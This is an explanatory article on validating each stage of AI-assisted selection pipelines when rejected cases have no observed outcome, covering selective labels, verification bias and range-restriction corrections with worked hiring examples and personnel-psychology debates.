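# Validating each stage of multi-step AI decision pipelines when rejected cases have no observed outcome

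## Decision pipelines and the outcomes they never reveal

A decision pipeline is a series of steps that narrows a large set of cases down to a small one. Employers use pipelines to hire, lenders use them to grant credit, and hospitals use them to decide which patients should go on from a quick test to an invasive one. The steps that take the least time and money come first, so interviewers, for example, meet only candidates who have passed a quicker screen. Language models now do much of the early work in some of these pipelines, and agents (language models that plan, search and use software tools over many steps) do some of the rest.

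The natural way to check whether each step of a decision pipeline works is to compare its decisions with what happened afterwards. This is usually impossible for rejected cases, because the rejection prevents the outcome that would show whether it was wrong. An applicant whom a model turns away never does the job, and a refused borrower neither repays nor defaults.

Early steps need their own checks because later steps cannot repair their errors. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruiting systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that even a perfect ranking model cannot help a qualified candidate whom the search never retrieved. Yet evaluation tends to focus on the end of the pipeline. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026) examined agent systems that build machine-learning models, a field where every finished run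 at least produces a result. Of the papers it cites, some evaluated only the final output, and most inferred the effect of intermediate decisions indirectly, for instance by removing a component and seeing how the final score changed.

### A pipeline of 10,000 applications

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 applications. A language-model screen scores each one and passes 2,000. An investigating agent checks the claims and past work in those 2,000 and passes 500. A human panel interviews the 500 and accepts 200. A year later, 150 of the 200 have turned out well.

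Each of the three steps is a *stage*, which scores cases and passes or rejects them. The *criterion* is the outcome a stage is meant to predict. Here it is whether an accepted applicant turns out well; for a lender it would be repayment, and for an investor it might be a company's survival. A stage's *selection rate* is the share of cases entering it that pass. Its *retention rate* is the share of all original cases still in the pipeline after that stage.

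| Stage | Cases entering | Cases passing | Selection rate | Retention rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language-model screen | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Investigating agent | 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 5% |
| Human panel | 500 | 200 | 40% | 2% |

The retention rate is the product of the selection rates so far: 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.02, so only 2% of the applications have outcomes. The other 9,800 have scores, and some also have an agent's report or a panel's notes.

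A stage's *validity* here means the correlation between its score and the criterion among all the cases it assesses. For the screen, those are all 10,000 applications; for the agent, the 2,000 that reach it; and for the panel, the 500 it interviews. Nobody has complete outcomes for any of these groups.

Real pipelines can have more stages and less complete records. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of a public employment agency that covered roughly 497,000 candidate–vacancy records across seven human and automated stages. But the auditor lacked data on candidates' qualifications and on what later happened with employers, so the audit could not establish whether the agency had selected the right people.

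### Rejected cases and pending cases

An outcome that nobody has observed is *censored*, either permanently or temporarily. The 9,800 applications above were rejected at some stage, so their outcomes will never be observed. The 200 accepted applicants also had no outcomes on the day the panel chose them, but those were observed later.

Pending outcomes can bias the measured success rate, because failures can show early but successes take the full follow-up period to confirm. Suppose the panel had accepted the 200 people evenly over one year, and the criterion is performance after twelve months. Six months after the last acceptance, only the first 100 people have completed their twelve months, and 75 of them did well. Ten of the other 100 have already quit, which counts as a failure. An analyst who includes every known result gets 75 successes in 110, or 68%, though the eventual figure is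 75%. Fixing a follow-up period in advance and comparing only people who have had time to complete it avoids this bias.

Even good studies can have short follow-up. Zhao and Wei report a field experiment that randomised 67,056 eligible job applications among interview conditions, including AI and human interviewers. The experiment measured whether recruits stayed at least one month, and had performance records for only some of those hired. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of the interview methods on the recorded outcomes, but observing later outcomes would still require longer follow-up.

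### What the accepted cases can and cannot show

Of the 200 accepted applicants, 75% turned out well. That rate measures the whole pipeline's acceptances, and it could occur with almost any quality of first stage. The table shows two imaginary pipelines with the same 2,000 good applications among the 10,000. In one, the screen picks at random and the later stages have all the skill, while in the other the screen is skilled and the later stages pick at random.

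| Good applications among... | Lottery screen | Skilled screen |
|---|---:|---:|
| all 10,000 applications | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| the 2,000 that the screen passes | 400 | 1,500 |
| the 500 that the agent passes | 250 | 375 |
| the 200 that the panel accepts | 150 | 150 |
| the 8,000 that the screen rejects | 1,600 | 500 |

The organisation sees only the fourth row. It should replace the first screen and keep the second, but it can't make that choice from its success rate. Without further assumptions, there could be anywhere from 150 to 9,950 good applications, so the pipeline may have found all of them or as few as 1.5%.

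The logs contain the screen's score for each accepted applicant, so one could correlate those scores with the 200 outcomes. That correlation carries some information, but selection distorts it, sometimes upward and sometimes downward. In *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues at Amazon simulated candidate pools in which they knew everyone's performance. In one pool, the correlation between assessment and performance was 0.780 among those hired but only 0.491 among all candidates, because the assessment did not predict performance for poorly qualified people, who were most of the candidates but few of the hires. In another pool, the correlation was lower among hires (0.643) than among all candidates (0.709).

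Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms which patients would receive a stent or bypass. They used patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, the models scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than chance.

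Schubert and colleagues suggest that the drop arises because doctors consider more than the ECG when deciding whom to test. A patient with a reassuring ECG tends to go for catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. A reassuring ECG can therefore go together with disease among tested patients, and a model trained on them learns that pattern, which does not hold among everyone else. Some of the drop may also come from the different outcomes used in the two sets of scores, since untested patients have no catheterisation result. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because models trained on the kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709.

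### Why a rejection is not a failure

Faced with 9,800 blanks, an analyst may be tempted to enter a zero in each. Zhao and Wei show what goes wrong by splitting the probability of an observed success into three factors. Let E = 1 if a case reaches the point where someone could act on it, A = 1 if they do act, and Y = 1 if the outcome is then good. For a given candidate and job,

P(Y = 1) = P(E = 1) × P(A = 1 | E = 1) × P(Y = 1 | A = 1, E = 1).

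The identity holds because an observed success requires the action, and the action requires that the case reached that stage. In the running example, E means that an application reaches the panel, and A means that the panel accepts it. Averaged over all applications, the factors are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.75. Their product is 0.015, which matches the 150 successes in 10,000 applications.

That 1.5% includes only *observed* successes, so it is a poor estimate of the share of applications that were good, which was 20% in both imaginary pipelines. If the screen had passed 4,000 applications and all the later rates had stayed the same, the figure would have doubled to 3% even though the applicants were no better. When E or A is zero, the later outcome is unknown, and Zhao and Wei recommend marking it as "structurally missing or censored".

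Filling in zeros also makes the screen look better than it is. If the analyst counts every rejected application as a failure, the screen appears to have made 8,000 correct rejections and missed none of the 150 successes. The lottery screen gets the same scores as the skilled one, because the analyst has used each screen's own decisions as evidence that those decisions were right.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical data in which analysts record patients without a laboratory test as healthy. The recorded label is the true condition multiplied by a test indicator, y × t, so it is zero whenever t is zero. A model trained on these labels will inherit the error. In their example, doctors under-test women for cardiovascular disease, and a model trained on the resulting records may recommend testing women even less often. Chang and Wiens use the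 term "disparate censorship" for false zeros that affect one group more than another.

### Three fields, one problem

Personnel psychologists encountered the problem first. They wanted the correlation between a test and job performance among applicants, but had performance data only for the people hired. Hiring removes low scorers, which narrows the spread of the remaining scores and changes the correlation. This is called *range restriction*, and it is direct if selection used the score in question and indirect if it used a related one. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, trace the correction formulas to Pearson in 1903 and cite Thorndike's 1949 treatment of the direct and indirect forms. They note that a true correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.33 if an employer keeps only the people above the mean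 on the test.

In diagnostic medicine, the same gap is called *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, only for men whose PSA exceeds some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive result get the definitive examination, the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition it detects) comes out too high and its specificity (the share of people without the condition it clears) too low. The 200 accepted applicants are an extreme case. The screen passed all of them, so its sensitivity on these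 cases is 100% and its specificity is zero, regardless of how good it really is.

Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Machine learning researchers were the last to take up this problem, when they tried to compare algorithms with human judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term *selective labels*. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the same problem from work for a small-loans company. He could check the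 algorithm where it would have refused loans that the loan officers had made, because those loans had repayment records, but not where it would have made loans the officers had refused. The same problem arises whenever a new screen would pass someone rejected by the screen it replaces.

### Missing at random

D'Amour notes a further difficulty with human decisions, which is that a loan officer may respond to "intangibles" that never enter the file. What an analyst can recover depends heavily on whether the decision-maker knew something relevant that the data omit. In the favourable case, outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that, given the recorded data, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on the outcome itself.

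Two applications may look the same in every recorded respect, yet one is accepted and the other rejected. The rejected application's outcome is "missing at random" if the reason for the difference had nothing to do with how either would have turned out. The accepted application's outcome can then stand in for the missing one. The term is misleading, because nothing has to be random in the everyday sense.

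Suppose 80 applicants with identical records reach the panel, the panel accepts 40, and 30 of those do well. If outcomes are missing at random, about 30 of the 40 rejected applicants would have done well too. But if the panel noticed something in the interviews that predicted later performance and that nobody wrote down, the true number might be 15. The logs are identical in both cases because they contain no outcomes for rejected applicants, so an analyst cannot test the missing-at-random assumption from the logs alone.

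Medical researchers make the same distinction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values (how often a positive or a negative result is right) remain unbiased if doctors decide whether to do the definitive examination based only on the result of the test under study. If other information about the patient also influences that decision, the predictive values become biased.

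When a language model screens applications, the organisation can keep each file and score, so the screening decision need not depend on anything unrecorded. Validating the screen is still difficult for two reasons. First, if the screen rejects everything below a fixed score, no accepted application has the same score as a rejected one, so any estimate for the rejected group must extrapolate. Chang and Wiens call the missing condition overlap. Second, of the 2,000 applications that the screen passed, 1,800 also lack outcomes because the agent or the panel stopped them. Judging the screen by the final 200 therefore requires assuming that the agent's and the panel's decisions also depend only on recorded information, which is harder to defend for a panel that interviews people face to face.

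### What an organisation needs to know about a stage

Validating a stage starts with its accuracy, meaning how well its score predicts the criterion among all the cases that enter it, including those it rejects. For the screen, those cases are 10,000 applications, 9,800 of which have no observed outcome.

An accurate stage may still be useless. If the agent mostly finds what the screen already detected, the organisation pays for an investigation that improves few decisions. The organisation therefore also needs to know the stage's *incremental validity*, which is what it adds to the stages already in place.

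A screen can also reject good applicants from one group more often than from another, and the success rate of the 200 who passed may not reveal this.

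## How selection distorts a stage's measured accuracy

Suppose the organisation in the running example accepts everyone its screen passes, so a year later it has outcomes for 2,000 of the 10,000 applications. The criterion is a performance rating on a scale rather than a yes or no. If the organisation correlates the screen's scores with the ratings of those 2,000 people, the result will probably be far below the screen's validity among all 10,000 applications, even if the screen works as intended. A real pipeline restricts the scores again at every later stage, which calls for further methods, but one stage is enough to show the problem.

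### Why the correlation falls and the regression line does not

If a screen has a validity of 0.50, and scores and ratings are each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among all applications, the regression line of ratings on scores has a slope of 0.50. The line shows the average rating at each score, so applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean get ratings that are, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean. Individual ratings scatter around the line because the score misses many things that affect performance. The line accounts for 0.50² = 0.25 of the variance in ratings, and the scatter accounts for the other 0.75.

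Now the screen keeps only the top 20%. Rejecting low scorers doesn't change how high scorers perform, so the average rating at each remaining score and the scatter around it stay the same, but the spread of the scores shrinks. If scores follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation among the top 20% is 0.468, and their variance is 0.219. The line now accounts for only 0.25 × 0.219 = 0.055 of the variance in ratings, while the scatter still contributes 0.75. The squared correlation is 0.055 / 0.805 = 0.068, so the correlation is 0.26.

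Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, calculated the same fall for a range of cutoffs. They also followed a second measure, not used in the selection, that had a true validity of 0.45 and correlated 0.50 with the first. In a pipeline, the first measure could be the current screen and the second a possible replacement.

| Share kept by the current screen | Standard deviation of its scores | Its observed correlation | Challenger's observed correlation |
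|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.701 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.603 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.468 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.371 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The current screen is a better predictor than the alternative, but on accepted cases alone it looks worse once it keeps 60% of cases or fewer, and it looks worse still as it gets stricter. An organisation that compares the two only on accepted cases could therefore replace a good screen with a weaker one.

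Selecting on the outcome itself does flatten the regression line. Dunbar and Linn generated 5,000 cases with a correlation of 0.60 between score and outcome. Keeping the half with the highest scores lowered the correlation to 0.398 but did not move the line. Keeping the half with the best outcomes lowered the correlation to 0.412 and made the line flatter. Something similar happens if poor performers leave before anyone rates them.

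### The correction for direct restriction

Because the line and the scatter are the same in both groups, an analyst can work back from the cases kept to the whole pool. Let r be the correlation among the cases kept. Let U be the standard deviation of the scores among all cases divided by their standard deviation among those kept. Among the cases kept, the ratio of explained to unexplained variance is r² / (1 − r²). Restoring the full spread of scores multiplies the explained part by U² and leaves the unexplained part alone, so the corrected correlation r_c satisfies

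r_c² / (1 − r_c²) = U² × r² / (1 − r²).

Solving for r_c gives the standard formula for direct restriction:

r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

In the example, U = 1 / 0.468 = 2.14 and r = 0.26. The numerator is 0.26 × 2.14 = 0.556. The denominator is √(1 + 0.0676 × 3.58) = 1.114. Dividing gives a validity of 0.50 among all applications.

Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* lists the conditions under which the formula works. The regression of the criterion on the score must be linear, the scatter around it must be equally wide at every score, and selection must depend on the score alone. The analyst must also know the standard deviation of scores among all cases. Scores need not be normally distributed. The example assumed normality only to convert "the top 20%" into a standard deviation of 0.468 for the selected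 cases. An organisation that has kept all 10,000 scores can compute both standard deviations directly.

The conditions on the line and the scatter must also hold below the cutoff, where there are no outcomes to check them. A plot of the accepted cases can reveal a curve above the cutoff, but extending the line below it is extrapolation. In the simulations that Dunbar and Linn review, the formula undercorrected when the line was flatter at extreme scores than in the middle, and it could overcorrect when the line was steeper there. It also tended to overcorrect when the scatter narrowed at the extremes and selection kept fewer than half the cases. In one of the Amazon simulations described earlier, the correlation among hires was already too high, and any U above 1 would raise it further.

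Dunbar and Linn also report a test on real data from seven Navy technical schools. The researcher had results for every student who completed a course, cut the data to the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and compared the corrected correlations with those from the full data. The corrected correlations were generally closer to the full-data values than the uncorrected ones, but they were often too high. The criterion was the number of days a student took to finish, which may have had an awkward distribution.

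A yes-or-no criterion, such as repayment, cannot meet the equal-scatter condition exactly, so the correction is only approximate. The outcome's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, and this changes with the score whenever the score predicts the outcome.

Correcting an estimate also increases its sampling error. For 100 accepted cases and a corrected correlation of 0.50, Dunbar and Linn give a standard error of 0.148 when U is 2.2, which is close to U's value in the example. The 95% interval is then roughly 0.21 to 0.79, so the screen could be weak or excellent. With 2,000 accepted cases, the margin would shrink to less than 0.07 either way.

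### When something else did the selecting

Often the score under study played no part in the selection. *Sampling Variance in the Correlation Coefficient Under Indirect Range Restriction* (Aguinis and Whitehead, 1997) describes an employer that hires people on a cognitive test and later gives its employees a new test to see whether it predicts their performance. If the two tests correlate, hiring on the first indirectly restricts the range of scores on the second. The paper quotes Thorndike's view that indirect restriction is "by far the most common" kind in personnel research.

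Indirect restriction usually narrows the scores much less than direct restriction does. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores among all applicants, and let s be the standard deviation of the selecting score among those kept, with 1 as its value among all applicants. The standard deviation of the other score among those kept is

√(1 − ρ²(1 − s²)).

If an employer keeps the top 20% of applicants on a score that correlates 0.30 with the new one, the new score's standard deviation among those kept is √(1 − 0.09 × 0.781) = 0.96 times its value among all applicants, so U for the new score is only 1.04. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2022) gives an equivalent formula and reports that this ratio stays at 0.90 or above as long as the two scores correlate 0.50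 or less and the employer keeps more than 10% of applicants.

Suppose the new score correlates 0.26 with performance among the people hired. An analyst who knows that the employer hired 20% of applicants might look up the matching U of 2.14 and overcorrect the estimate to 0.50. With the new score's own U of 1.04, the same formula gives 0.27.

Even 0.27 may be wrong, because the old score can affect the correlation through the criterion too. If people got in on a score that itself predicts performance, the range of performance among them is narrower as well. A formula for three variables takes this into account. Let x be the new score, y the criterion and z the score that did the selecting. The lower-case r's are correlations among the people kept, and U_z is the ratio of standard deviations for z:

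r_c = [r_xy + r_xz r_yz (U_z² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_xz²(U_z² − 1)] × [1 + r_yz²(U_z² − 1)]}.

Suppose the old score had a validity of 0.50 among all applicants. Among those kept, its correlation with performance is then 0.26, and its correlation with the new score is 0.15. With U_z = 2.14, the formula gives the new score a validity of 0.34. The naive correction to 0.50 was therefore far too large, but leaving the new score's correlation uncorrected at 0.26 would have understated its validity by about a quarter.

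The challenger in Dunbar and Linn's table also shows that a correlation can be well off even when the scores have nearly their full spread. When the current screen keeps the top 20%, the standard deviation of the challenger's scores falls only to about 0.90, but their correlation with the criterion falls from 0.45 to 0.32.

### Predictive and concurrent studies

Personnel psychologists validate a test in two main ways. In a *predictive* study, they give it to applicants and collect performance data later. In a *concurrent* study, they give it to people who already hold the job and compare their scores with their current performance. A concurrent study is quicker, but its sample contains only people the employer selected earlier by some other method. An organisation does much the same when it tests a new model on previously accepted cases whose outcomes it already knows.

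The distinction matters because a concurrent study normally has no applicant scores from which to calculate U. A researcher doing a meta-analysis therefore has U for only a few of the studies. Researchers usually averaged the known values and applied the average to every study.

In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute this error to researchers applying a large correction to studies that needed a small one. The formulas were sound, but the known values of U came from predictive studies, where employers had often used the test to select people and restriction could be severe. About 80% of the studies in a typical meta-analysis were concurrent, where the employer had selected people on something else and restriction was usually slight.

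One of the 2022 article's examples is Salgado and colleagues' European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests, which covered 120 studies but had values of U for only 20, with an average of 1.61. Corrections for restriction and for errors in the performance measure raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. The researchers inferred some of the values of U from hiring rates instead of measured standard deviations, and this method works only if the employer selected on the test alone.

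Data from 174 American colleges show how inaccurate such an inference can be. The colleges offered places to 62% of applicants on average. If they had chosen on SAT scores alone, U would have been 1.54, but the measured average was 1.2 because admissions officers also considered other things.

The revision changed some of the field's best-known figures. The table compares the 2022 estimates with those in Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary.

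| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

All these estimates include a correction for unreliable criteria, since two supervisors rating the same employee often disagree. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a reliability of 0.60 turns 0.20 into 0.26. An analyst who also corrects for range restriction should correct for unreliability first, because the reliability estimate usually comes from the restricted group. Some of the changes in the table come from newer data rather than range restriction.

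Validity also varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an organisation can't assume that its own interviews achieve the average of 0.42.

Sackett and colleagues made no correction for restriction where they had no sound basis for estimating U, a policy they call the "principle of conservative estimation". They reason that when restriction is probably small, correcting with a large borrowed U can cause a large overestimate, whereas making no correction causes only a small underestimate.

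### The replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected and identified conditions under which restriction does matter in concurrent studies. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, a commentary on the 2023 article, adds that the correction can be substantial even when the standard deviation among employees is at least 90% of that among applicants. Dunbar and Linn's challenger supports this point, since its correlation fell by more than a quarter although its spread fell by only about a tenth.

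Critics also questioned whether predictive and concurrent studies differ so much in range restriction. Older meta-analyses had found similar observed validities in both, which would be surprising if only the predictive studies had heavy restriction. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because applicants and employees differ in other ways, including how hard they try and how much reason they have to fake their answers.

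Much of the argument concerns the US Employment Service's studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery, which produced the old figure of 0.51 for cognitive ability. John Hunter used employees pooled across many jobs to stand in for applicants and got a U of about 1.5. Sackett and colleagues found this implausible, because nearly every employer would have had to hire very selectively on a test almost identical to the one under study. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a U of only 1.06. Hunter's defenders replied that he had used recorded standard deviations, and that one should not discard data because they look too extreme. They also cited a finding that applicants for a particular job vary only about 10% less than the workforce as a whole. Adjusting for that would lower Hunter's U to about 1.35, which would still mean a large correction.

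In their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. They object to correcting studies that do not record how the employees got their jobs. They accept that restriction can be large in a concurrent study, for instance if the old and new tests correlate above 0.70 and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer, but they doubt that such studies are common. Morris (2023) complains more generally that meta-analysts often apply statistical corrections without enough evidence that their data meet the assumptions.

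Newer data complicate both positions. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, analysed 649 validity coefficients for cognitive ability from four periods. They found that applicants for a given occupation have become more alike over time, which they attribute to rising education and employers' use of degrees as a stand-in for ability. Researchers who use national norms as the unrestricted group therefore correct too much. Corrections based on recent applicant pools are minimal in about 75% of cases. The study supports the charge of overcorrection but attributes the error to the choice of comparison group.

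Fine (2025) compared an assessment's validity in about 2,900 incumbents and 2,900 applicants, drawn from consumers of two large financial institutions, using the same performance measure for both groups. The applicant data had no range restriction, yet validity did not differ significantly between the groups. This fits the view that restriction in concurrent studies is often small. However, the applicants showed signs of trying to make a good impression, which could have lowered the assessment's validity in that group and hidden some restriction among the incumbents.

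Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) point out in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that the 2022 ranking of selection methods puts corrected validities beside uncorrected ones, so one method may outrank another only because its validity was corrected. They recommend treating range restriction the same way for every method and testing how much the results depend on the assumptions. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that conservative estimation has a narrow meaning and that most of the criticisms concern other choices.

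Bobko and colleagues' point about rankings applies to anyone choosing between stages. A comparison between the current screen and a challenger means little if the organisation corrects only one of their correlations. The dispute over U arises mostly because information is missing. An organisation that holds its own applicants' scores can measure U instead of borrowing a value.

### What to log

Calculating the unrestricted standard deviation requires a record of every case's score, including those the stage rejected. Many systems make this impossible by keeping only a pass or fail for rejected cases or deleting their files. Published norms for the same test are a poor substitute. Sackett and colleagues are very sceptical of norms from the general population, and a model's spread of scores on a public benchmark would be no better as an estimate of its spread among one organisation's applicants.

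The organisation also needs to record what decided each case. If the screen passed exactly those above a fixed score, restriction is direct and the simple formula applies. This is very rare in hiring, but an automated screen can work this way. If recruiters rescued some low scorers, or if the system added the screen's score to another and applied a cutoff to the total, restriction is indirect. The log should then contain the total, the cutoff and every override. If the two scores vary equally and do not correlate negatively, each correlates at least 0.71 with their total, so the restriction can still be considerable. If people acted on unrecorded reasons, no formula based on the logged scores will fully undo the selection.

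The scores also need to be comparable. If the organisation changed the model or the prompt during the year, the standard deviation of all the scores mixes two scales, so each version needs its own U.

A challenger that has never been used for selection must be scored on rejected cases as well as accepted ones. Sackett and colleagues suggest a version of this for hiring, in which the employer runs a concurrent study and also gives the new test to a group of applicants without using their results. For a model that reads stored files, this may only mean running it again on the 8,000 rejected applications. The rerun gives the unrestricted spread of the challenger's scores and their correlation with the old screen, but no new outcomes. If the organisation has no credible value for U, Sackett and colleagues advise reporting the uncorrected correlation and explaining that it is probably too low.

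### AUC, precision and recall

Machine-learning teams seldom report correlations and are more likely to use AUC (the AUROC described earlier), precision (the share of passed cases that are good) and recall (another name for sensitivity). The correction for correlation works because, when the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, one number, U, captures the whole effect of selection. But AUC depends on how the scores of good and bad cases overlap, and selection changes the shape of both score distributions.

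Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, measured the effect by simulation. In one set of runs, the classifier's score correlated 0.50 with an unseen tendency to be a positive case, and half of all cases were positive. In a random sample, the AUC averaged 0.730. When the test data included only the half of cases that the classifier scored highest, the AUC fell to 0.643. When a different, highly predictive classifier, uncorrelated with the first, selected the test data, the AUC rose to 0.804.

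To correct for this, Cook assumes that the score and the unseen tendency follow a joint normal distribution, estimates their correlation and the share of positives from the selected cases, and calculates the AUC that these imply. He tested the method on a model that predicted which white wines experts would rate as good. The model's AUC was 0.83 on all the test wines and 0.60 on the half it ranked highest. From that half, the method estimated the full AUC as 0.81, even though the scores were clearly not normal. This is encouraging, but it is one dataset, and a cutoff that kept only 20% of the wines would have required much more extrapolation.

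Selection affects precision and recall differently. The skilled screen from the earlier table passed 1,500 of the 2,000 good applications. Suppose a stricter cutoff would pass 1,000 applications, 900 of them good. The table below compares the results of the stricter cutoff for all applications with its results for only the 2,000 applications that the current cutoff passes.

| Measure at the stricter cutoff | All 10,000 applications | The 2,000 already passed |
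|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Recall | 900 / 2,000 = 45% | 900 / 1,500 = 60% |
| Specificity | 7,900 / 8,000 = 98.75% | 400 / 500 = 80% |

Measured precision is correct because every application above the stricter cutoff also cleared the old one, so its outcome is known. This holds only if the score alone decided who passed and the new cutoff is at least as strict as the old one. Measured recall is too high and measured specificity too low, as with verification bias in medical tests, and Cook proves that this happens at any such cutoff. To correct the recall figure, the organisation would need to know that the screen rejected 500 good applications. Cook's method can estimate that number, but the estimate depends on the shape he assumes for the part of the distribution where no outcomes were observed.

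## Estimating validity across several stages

Corrections for a single cutoff are not enough when the agent also selects applicants. Suppose the organisation accepts all 500 applicants who pass the agent and has a performance rating for each of them a year later. The screen's cutoff and then the agent's cutoff each restricted the range of its own stage's scores directly and the other stage's scores indirectly.

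Personnel psychologists call this a *multiple-hurdle design*, because a case must pass each stage to reach the next. The US Transportation Security Administration hired airport screeners this way. After an online application, eligible candidates took a computerised test battery, which 48% passed. Those who passed then had an interview and physical and medical tests, and 86% of them passed this stage. *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs* (Mendoza, Bard and colleagues, 2004) noted that the literature had no correction for such systems, and provided one that treats the rejected cases as missing data.

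| Applications | Screen's score | Agent's score | Outcome |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 8,000 that the screen rejects | known | missing | missing |
| 1,500 that the agent rejects | known | known | missing |
| 500 that the organisation accepts | known | known | known |

Statisticians call this pattern *monotone*, because a case that lacks one value also lacks every later one. The screen's score alone determines which cases lack an agent's score, but explaining which cases lack an outcome requires both scores. If the two cutoffs determined every decision, the outcomes are missing at random given both scores, but not given the agent's score alone.

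This can be difficult when different organisations run the stages. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes the same pattern with a recruitment agency as the first stage and the employer as the second. An employer that never receives the agency's scores cannot apply the correction, even if its own records are complete.

The strictest early stage usually accounts for most of the missing data. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, expresses a candidate's chance of ever getting a definitive test as the product of the passage rates at each stage, so a low early rate limits the evidence "however permissive later stages are". Here the screen accounts for 8,000 of the 9,500 missing outcomes, so relaxing the agent's cutoff could recover at most 1,500.

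### Two equally valid scores

Suppose the screen's score and the agent's score each have a validity of 0.40 among all 10,000 applications and correlate 0.50 with each other. The two scores and the outcome are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The screen keeps the top 20% of applications by its score, and the agent keeps the top quarter of those by its own score.

| Quantity | All 10,000 | 2,000 past the screen | 500 past the agent |
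|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correlation of screen's score with outcome | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Correlation of agent's score with outcome | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Slope of outcome on screen's score alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Slope of outcome on agent's score alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Slope of agent's score on screen's score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
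| Weights of outcome on both scores together | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.27 |

If the organisation had outcomes for everyone who passed the screen, the agent's score would look much more valid than the screen's (0.29 against 0.20), although the two are equally valid. Henderson (2021), using simulated data, validity reports and a study of firefighters, similarly found that validating a new test on people already in the job generally favours the new test. Once the agent has applied its own cutoff, the screen's score looks slightly better instead, so the ranking depends on where the cutoffs fall.

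The weights in the last row do not change. They come from a regression that predicts the outcome from both scores, and each equals (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.27. As with a single cutoff, selection changes the number of cases at each pair of scores but not their average outcome.

Mendoza and colleagues show that only two regressions remain unbiased in a two-hurdle design: the regression of the outcome on both scores, fitted to the accepted cases, and the regression of the later score on the earlier one, fitted to everyone who passed the first stage. The regression of the outcome on either score alone is biased, as are all the correlations, including the multiple correlation of the outcome with both scores.

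The regression has to include both scores. With the screen's score alone, the slope is still correct after the screen's cutoff but falls from 0.40 to 0.30 after the agent's cutoff. Applicants with modest screen scores get past the agent only if their agent scores are unusually high for that level, which raises the average outcome at the low end of the screen's scores and flattens the line.

### Working back to the whole pool

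Pearson in 1903 and Lawley in 1943 worked out how to recover the correlations in the whole pool from quantities that selection does not change. The *Pearson–Lawley correction* combines the regression slopes and the scatter around them, both taken from the selected cases, with the spread in the whole pool of the scores used for selection. When there are several stages, the analyst has to work through them in order.

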